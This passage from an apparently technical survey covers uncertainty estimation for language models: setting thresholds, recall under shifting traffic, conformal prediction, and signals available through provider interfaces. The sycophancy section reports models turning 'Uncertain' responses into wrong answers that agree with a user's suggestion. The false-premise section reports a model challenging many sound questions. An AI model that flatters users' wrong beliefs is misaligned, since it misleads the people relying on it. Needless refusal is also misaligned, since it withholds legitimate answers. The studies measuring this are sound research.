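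Ruscio and Thompson also raised the right token's support in the final hidden state to the level typical of successful answers. This made the model choose that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. A deployed system couldn't use this correction or the test of the middle layers, because both require knowing the right token in advance.

Someone can change a prompt without knowing the right answer. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly with one prompt format but not with another. Copying the internal state from the successful prompt into the failed one, before the last quarter of the layers, recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of the cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied from a different question. The successful prompt's internal state therefore contained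 information about the particular fact.

### What another wording can expose

Changing the prompt can expose an error if the model has stored the right answer and gives it in response to the new prompt. This is possible for the hallucinations despite knowledge in *HACK*, because the model answered the same questions correctly in another format. Asking from another perspective, as DiverseAgentEntropy does, could also expose some associated hallucinations. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may still answer "Hawaii" when asked which state issued his birth certificate. Cheang and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

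Changing the prompt once will miss many of these errors. In *HACK*, high-certainty errors on Natural Questions were more likely than other errors to recur under a different introduction. When certainty was measured by token probability, 26% to 41% of the high-certainty errors that either of two prompts produced were produced by both. If each prompt produced the same number, 41% to 58% of the errors from one would recur under the other. These prompts changed only the introduction, not the question, so approaching the question from a new perspective might expose more errors.

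A model can also recover a stored fact by reasoning before it answers. A difference between its quick answer and its reasoned one would then be a sign of uncertainty, but the system would have to generate both.

The system needs outside evidence if the model has never learned the right answer, or has learned a false one that it gives however the question is worded. For example, rewording the question would not help with the Petrov who is missing from the training data, or with a false date that appears throughout that data.

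A second model may have learned a fact that the first one lacks, but it can also be confidently wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, judged whether text contained hallucinations. For several of the models, 10% to 30% of wrong judgments had a confidence of at least 0.9. If both models learned the same false date, the system would need a trustworthy document to correct the error.

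## Setting a threshold and acting on ordinary user traffic

Checking an answer against a document or a second model takes time and money, so a system can't do it for every question. It needs a rule for when an uncertainty score is high enough to justify the check, usually a threshold. The system answers if the score is below the threshold and does something else if the score is above it.

### From a score to an action

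If the score is a calibrated probability of error, a developer can work out thresholds from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units and passing the question to a person costs 1. A warning halves the harm of a wrong answer but costs 0.2, because it also makes right answers less useful. For an answer with probability p of being wrong, the expected costs are

- 10p for a plain answer,
- 5p + 0.2 for an answer with a warning,
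- 1 for passing the question on.

Expected loss is lowest with a plain answer when p is below 0.04, with a warning when p is between 0.04 and 0.16, and with sending the question to a person when p is above 0.16.

A search can replace the person if a document is likely to contain the missing fact. Asking the user for clarification helps only if the question is ambiguous, and the system has to detect that ambiguity separately.

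A developer can also let the model decide. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence in the options they chose. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain, and modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty),

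where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half of the time. If β₀ is 4, β₁ is −10 and difficulty plays no part, it is 0.4.

Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. When Kumaran and colleagues strengthened the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less often. The models could also apply a threshold stated in the prompt. But a fifth model, Llama-3.1-70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, so developers can't assume a model's own threshold suits their application. A threshold stated in the prompt also doesn't stop confident errors, because the model applies it to the same confidence.

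### When the mix of questions changes

Most uncertainty scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so developers grade a sample of answers and choose the threshold that gives the result they want on that sample. For example, they might want a recall of 80%, which means the threshold catches 80% of the errors.

Suppose a sample contains 100 errors. Most are about obscure facts, where the model tends to be uncertain, and the rest are common misconceptions, where it tends to be confident. The developer picks a threshold that catches 80 of the 100 errors. After deployment, users ask fewer questions about obscure facts.

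| Kind of error | In the sample | Caught | In use | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (90% caught) | 80 | 72 | 40 | 36 |
| Misconceptions (40% caught) | 20 | 8 | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 |

Recall falls from 80% to 60%, although the estimator works exactly as well as before on each kind of question.

The share of flags that are false alarms depends on how often the model is wrong, even if recall stays the same. For example, a threshold might flag 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 160 wrong answers and 120 right ones, so 57% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and about 142 right ones, so only 22% are. People checking the flagged answers would then spend most of their time on right ones.

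A good AUROC doesn't prevent any of this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.50, and on a new set of questions the right answers score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.45. The AUROC is 1, but the threshold catches no errors because every score is below it. The probe for Ministral-8B had the same problem when its threshold came from TriviaQA and was used on questions about cities.

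### Nineteen methods with thresholds from other questions

Bakman and colleagues measured how far thresholds miss their targets in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and the 16 that don't need internal states on GPT-4o-mini. For each target recall from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, they chose a threshold on 500 calibration questions and applied it to 1,000 test questions. The average recall error is

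ARE = average of |target recall − actual recall|.

If the targets were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the actual values were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the ARE would be 0.13. The ARE doesn't show whether a threshold caught too many errors or too few.

The table gives the ARE on TriviaQA for thresholds set using three sets of calibration questions: other TriviaQA questions, Natural Questions (NQ), and the maths problems in GSM8K. Eccentricity measures how much sampled answers differ. LARS is a small trained model that uses the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities.

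| Method | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, NQ | Llama, GSM8K | GPT, TriviaQA | GPT, NQ | GPT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
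| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | – | – | – |

With calibration questions from TriviaQA itself, 17 of the 19 methods had an ARE below 0.05 for Llama. One exception was stated confidence, probably because so many answers have the same stated confidence. If half of the wrong answers have a stated confidence of 95%, moving the threshold past 95 changes recall by 50 points at once, and no threshold can reach the recall targets in between.

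Thresholds set on maths problems were much less reliable for many methods. With P(True) on Llama, they missed by an average of 26 percentage points. LARS had trained on all three question sets and still had an ARE of 0.289 for GPT-4o-mini, so unfamiliar questions can't fully explain the errors. Only four methods kept their ARE below 0.10 in every test, including those on GSM8K: semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer.

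For GPT-4o-mini, however, only LARS was below 0.05 with TriviaQA calibration, and ten of the 16 methods did better with thresholds from Natural Questions. This may be because GPT-4o-mini gets few TriviaQA questions wrong, so a sample of 500 contains too few errors to set a threshold accurately. Developers of accurate systems may therefore need to mark a lot of answers.

### Chat history, typing errors and a request for confidence

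Benchmark questions usually come without earlier conversation or typing mistakes, unlike questions from users. Bakman and colleagues put three other questions and their answers before each new question, either of the same type or of a different type. This had little or no negative effect on any method except the one based on attention patterns. For GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, earlier maths problems improved the methods based on token probabilities. Replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting one or two characters in the question also made little difference.

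An instruction to sound confident reduced performance more. For Llama, the added text began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty." For GPT-4o-mini, an automated search tried 15 rounds of prompts on 150 questions and kept the one that most reduced the performance of three methods. That prompt told the model to embellish its certainty whether or not the information was accurate. It mainly hurt methods based on token probabilities and had less effect on methods that compare sampled answers.

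Few users would write the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but the one for Llama resembles an instruction a company might give an assistant. A developer who adds such an instruction should choose the threshold again. These tests measured only PRR, and a prompt that leaves PRR unchanged can still move many scores across a threshold.

### Long answers

Like Farquhar and colleagues with biographies, Bakman and colleagues scored each claim in a long answer separately. They had GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims and then split the results again, since the first attempt often left several facts in one sentence. They compared three ways of scoring a claim such as "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge":

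- Treat the claim as an answer to the user's original question.
- Write a new question, such as "Who designed the Forth Bridge?", and score the claim as an answer to that.
- Write the new question, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If it doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

The third way usually worked best and the first worked worst. Averaging over five questions per claim helped further. Every method still had a lower PRR than on short questions, and PRR was lower on answers about varied subjects than on biographies.

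A threshold that looks strict for single claims can be lenient for whole answers. If 5% of the claims that pass the threshold are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 passing claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

### Averaging the scores

Different methods make different mistakes, so combining them may help. Bakman and colleagues combined all the methods available for each model, using 100 calibration questions to put the scores on a common scale. Normalising a score (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) doesn't require marked answers, but calibrating it does. The table gives the PRR.

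| Combination | Llama, TriviaQA | GPT, TriviaQA | Llama, GSM8K | GPT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Simple averaging beat the best single method in only one of the four columns and did clearly worse for Llama on GSM8K, although Bakman and colleagues call it very effective. The linear model was more dependable, since it never fell below the best single method. A developer doesn't know in advance which method will be best, so an average that comes close to it may still be worthwhile. But the average takes a lot of computation, because several of the methods need sampled answers or rewordings. Averaging two or three scores that the system already has would take much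 less, but Bakman and colleagues did not test small combinations.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

A threshold chosen for its recall on a sample comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one, but for a set of answers instead of a single one. The developer chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. The developer takes n questions with known answers and gives each a nonconformity score, for example 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold.

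Suppose α is 0.2 and nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Then k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. For a new question, the model gives 1890 a probability of 0.55, 1883 a probability of 0.35 and 1897 a probability of 0.10. Their scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90, so the set contains 1890 and 1883, the two answers with scores below the threshold.

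The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. The right answer's score for the new question is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the chance that it is among the eight lowest is at least 8 in 10. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every option always contains the right answer.

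The guarantee holds on average over questions. If the sets contain the right answer for all of the easy 80% of questions and half of the hard 20%, they contain it for 90% overall. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to a particular set. No method can promise the same coverage for every question without assumptions about the data. The set also doesn't show which answer is most likely to be right, so a user shown "1890 or 1883" still has to choose.

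Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) therefore uses conformal calibration both to decide whether to answer or abstain and to select a set from the model's sampled answers. The selected set cannot include the right answer if it never appears in the sample.

### When the calibration no longer fits

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions don't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, changing only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. Operators often lower the precision to save memory. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and did so 90.2% of the time when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings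 differed, the average fell to 63.9% and the worst case to 50.8%.

For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two options from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. A threshold that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.35 then excludes the second option, although the model and the question are the same. The effect varied between models and question sets, and sometimes the sets of options became larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the threshold that keeps the most options, which preserves the guarantee for all of the settings but produces larger sets.

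In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) account for changes in the questions by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They turn both sets of questions into vectors and train a classifier to tell the sets apart. They use its output to estimate how much more common each kind of question is in the new traffic. They also include an infinite score with a weight equal to the largest one, which makes the threshold more cautious.

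In the example with nine scores, suppose that the questions with scores of 0.70 and 0.90 get a weight of 3 and the others keep a weight of 1. The nine weights sum to 13, and the extra weight of 3 brings the total to 16. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 80% of the total, or 12.8. The cumulative weight is 10 at a score of 0.70 and 13 at 0.90, so the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.90. The set for the new question now also includes 1897.

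Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other, with a target coverage of 90%. For every model, standard conformal prediction fell well short of the target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. The weighted version raised the median coverage for every model, with modestly larger prediction sets. But its guarantee allows coverage to fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the model performs on similar questions from the two subjects. Measuring that difference would require marked answers from the new subject. The method also needs a batch of recent user questions, so it can't adapt to the first question of a new kind.

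Other researchers try to do without marked answers. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) addresses cases where data protection rules prevent developers from getting such answers. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) calibrates scores computed from the sampled answers alone. These scores depend on how typical an answer is of the model's other answers, so a misconception that the model repeats every time will score as typical.

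### Questions that suggest an answer

Users often include their own guess, as in "The Forth Bridge opened in 1883, didn't it?" Such a question can put the same pressure on the model as a researcher's misleading prompt, even though the user only wants to know the date.

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added "I believe the answer is Yes" or "I believe the answer is No" to 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". When the user's stated belief was wrong, accuracy fell in five of six settings, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

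Individual answers changed more than this figure suggests. Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones and 18.4% to "Uncertain". Since overall accuracy fell by much less, many other answers must have become right, and some of the changes may be variation between runs. More worryingly, with reasoning turned on, a wrong suggestion turned 56.1% of Qwen's "Uncertain" responses and 39.8% of Doubao's into wrong answers that agreed with the user. A system that relied on the model to answer "Uncertain" would have had no warning on these questions.

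When the models were told to judge the facts independently, Qwen's accuracy rose by up to 7.2 points, but the other two models' accuracy didn't rise. In some settings, the instruction also made right answers more likely to change to "Uncertain".

In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) measured how suggestions affect uncertainty scores. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of three open models on reasoning and knowledge questions by 7 to 20 points. Yet they barely changed the Brier score of estimates based on token probabilities, and the score improved by about 0.10 when all the suggestions were right. The researchers conclude that uncertainty estimates are generally robust to suggestions.

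This conclusion is too optimistic for a system with a fixed threshold. They refitted the curve that converts scores to probabilities for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, which a deployed system couldn't do. The Brier score also improves when accuracy moves away from 50%, even if the estimates contain no information about individual answers. A system that always states the average accuracy has a Brier score of 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.16 at 80%. Against that baseline, the standard estimates explained only 2% to 6% of the variation in correctness. Fitting separate curves for questions with and without a suggestion, and for how sure the user sounded, raised this to between 5% and 13%. A deployed system could do the same if it can recognise suggestions.

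Some change in confidence may be reasonable, since *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's belief as something that can count as evidence. In tests on MMLU, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, and better calibrated when it was presented as the user's. A system that asks for stated confidence in a separate call can therefore improve calibration by putting the answer in the user's message.

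Small differences in wording also affect how often models agree. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models to confirm personal choices, such as a name for a cat. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by an average of 27 points. Compared with a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?". These choices have no right answer, so the results don't show how often agreement leads to errors, but they suggest that developers should include several ways of asking for confirmation when choosing a threshold for yes-or-no questions.

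### Questions with a false premise

Some questions have no right answer because they assume something false, such as "Why did the Forth Bridge collapse in 1879?" (The bridge that collapsed that year was the Tay Bridge.) *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model deployed on users' devices answered 69% of 110 such questions as if the premise were true. Comparable Gemma and Llama models did so for about 26% and 13%. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of ordinary questions, but it often failed to refuse when it should have.

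A threshold on answer confidence would do little to stop these errors. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 real Reddit questions, half of which had a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROCs for detecting false premises.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
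| Words in the question | 0.59 |
| Logistic-regression probe on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means probe on hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

Wagner then told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering. It challenged 74% of the questions with a false premise, but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner used this instruction only for questions the probe flagged, these shares fell to 42% and 14%. In the balanced sample, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%. But only about a quarter of the questions in the full Reddit collection have a false premise. At that rate, only half of the challenges would be justified even with the probe.

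A system can use two thresholds and answer only if the question seems answerable and the answer seems likely to be right. On another question set, this let Llama-3.1-8B give 75% of its right answers while meeting limits on both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a single threshold on confidence. But the test included only 16 right answers, so these percentages represent 12 answers and 5. The limit on wrong answers was also lenient, since it let the system give up to half of its wrong answers.

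### What the interfaces return

The choice of signal also depends on what the provider's interface returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, says that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to this interface and its newer one, Responses, on November 17, 2026, but that doesn't mean either model accepts every setting.

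Developers' posts on OpenAI's forum describe whether earlier models support token probabilities and temperature settings. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering, accepts a request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities, although one developer got some from GPT-5.1. *Temperature in GPT-5 models* includes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1. According to a post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, more of the later reasoning models accept a temperature setting when the developer turns reasoning off.

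These posts don't establish what GPT-6.2 accepts, so a developer should send a test request before relying on token probabilities. Access can also depend on the interface used for the same model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a post on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin describes a failed request for Gemini 2.0 Flash's token probabilities through a mode designed to work like OpenAI's interface.

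Repeated sampling is still possible at a fixed temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, but the answer shown to the user is then also a random sample. Reasoning text is another possible signal, but access to it may be partial. OpenAI lists settings for the amount of reasoning and for a summary of it. A summary can leave out false starts and reversals, and it doesn't include the hidden states that a probe needs.

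For each signal, the table lists the access required and the number of calls to the answering model, including the call that writes the answer.

| Signal | Access needed | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on question text (MetaUE) | Text in use; logits during training | 1 |
| Probe on the question's hidden state | Hidden states | 1 |
| P(Yes) before answering | Logits; hidden states too for Internal Confidence | 2, one without generated text |
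| Sequence probability or token entropy | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Logit Magnitude | Logits | 1 |
| Feature Gaps | Hidden states | 1 |
| Open model that reads a closed model's answer | Text from the closed model; logits from the open one | 1, plus one pass of the open model |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1, or 2 if asked separately |
| P(True) | Token probabilities or logits | 2, one without further generated text |
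| Answer that begins with an expression of doubt | Text, and control over the reply's opening words | 2 |
| Agreement among samples or semantic entropy | Text | about 6 to 11, plus comparisons of meaning |
| DINCo | Text; works better with token probabilities | about 10 |
| Inv-Entropy | Text | 10 per round, plus writing the rewordings |
| DiverseAgentEntropy | Text | about 25 |
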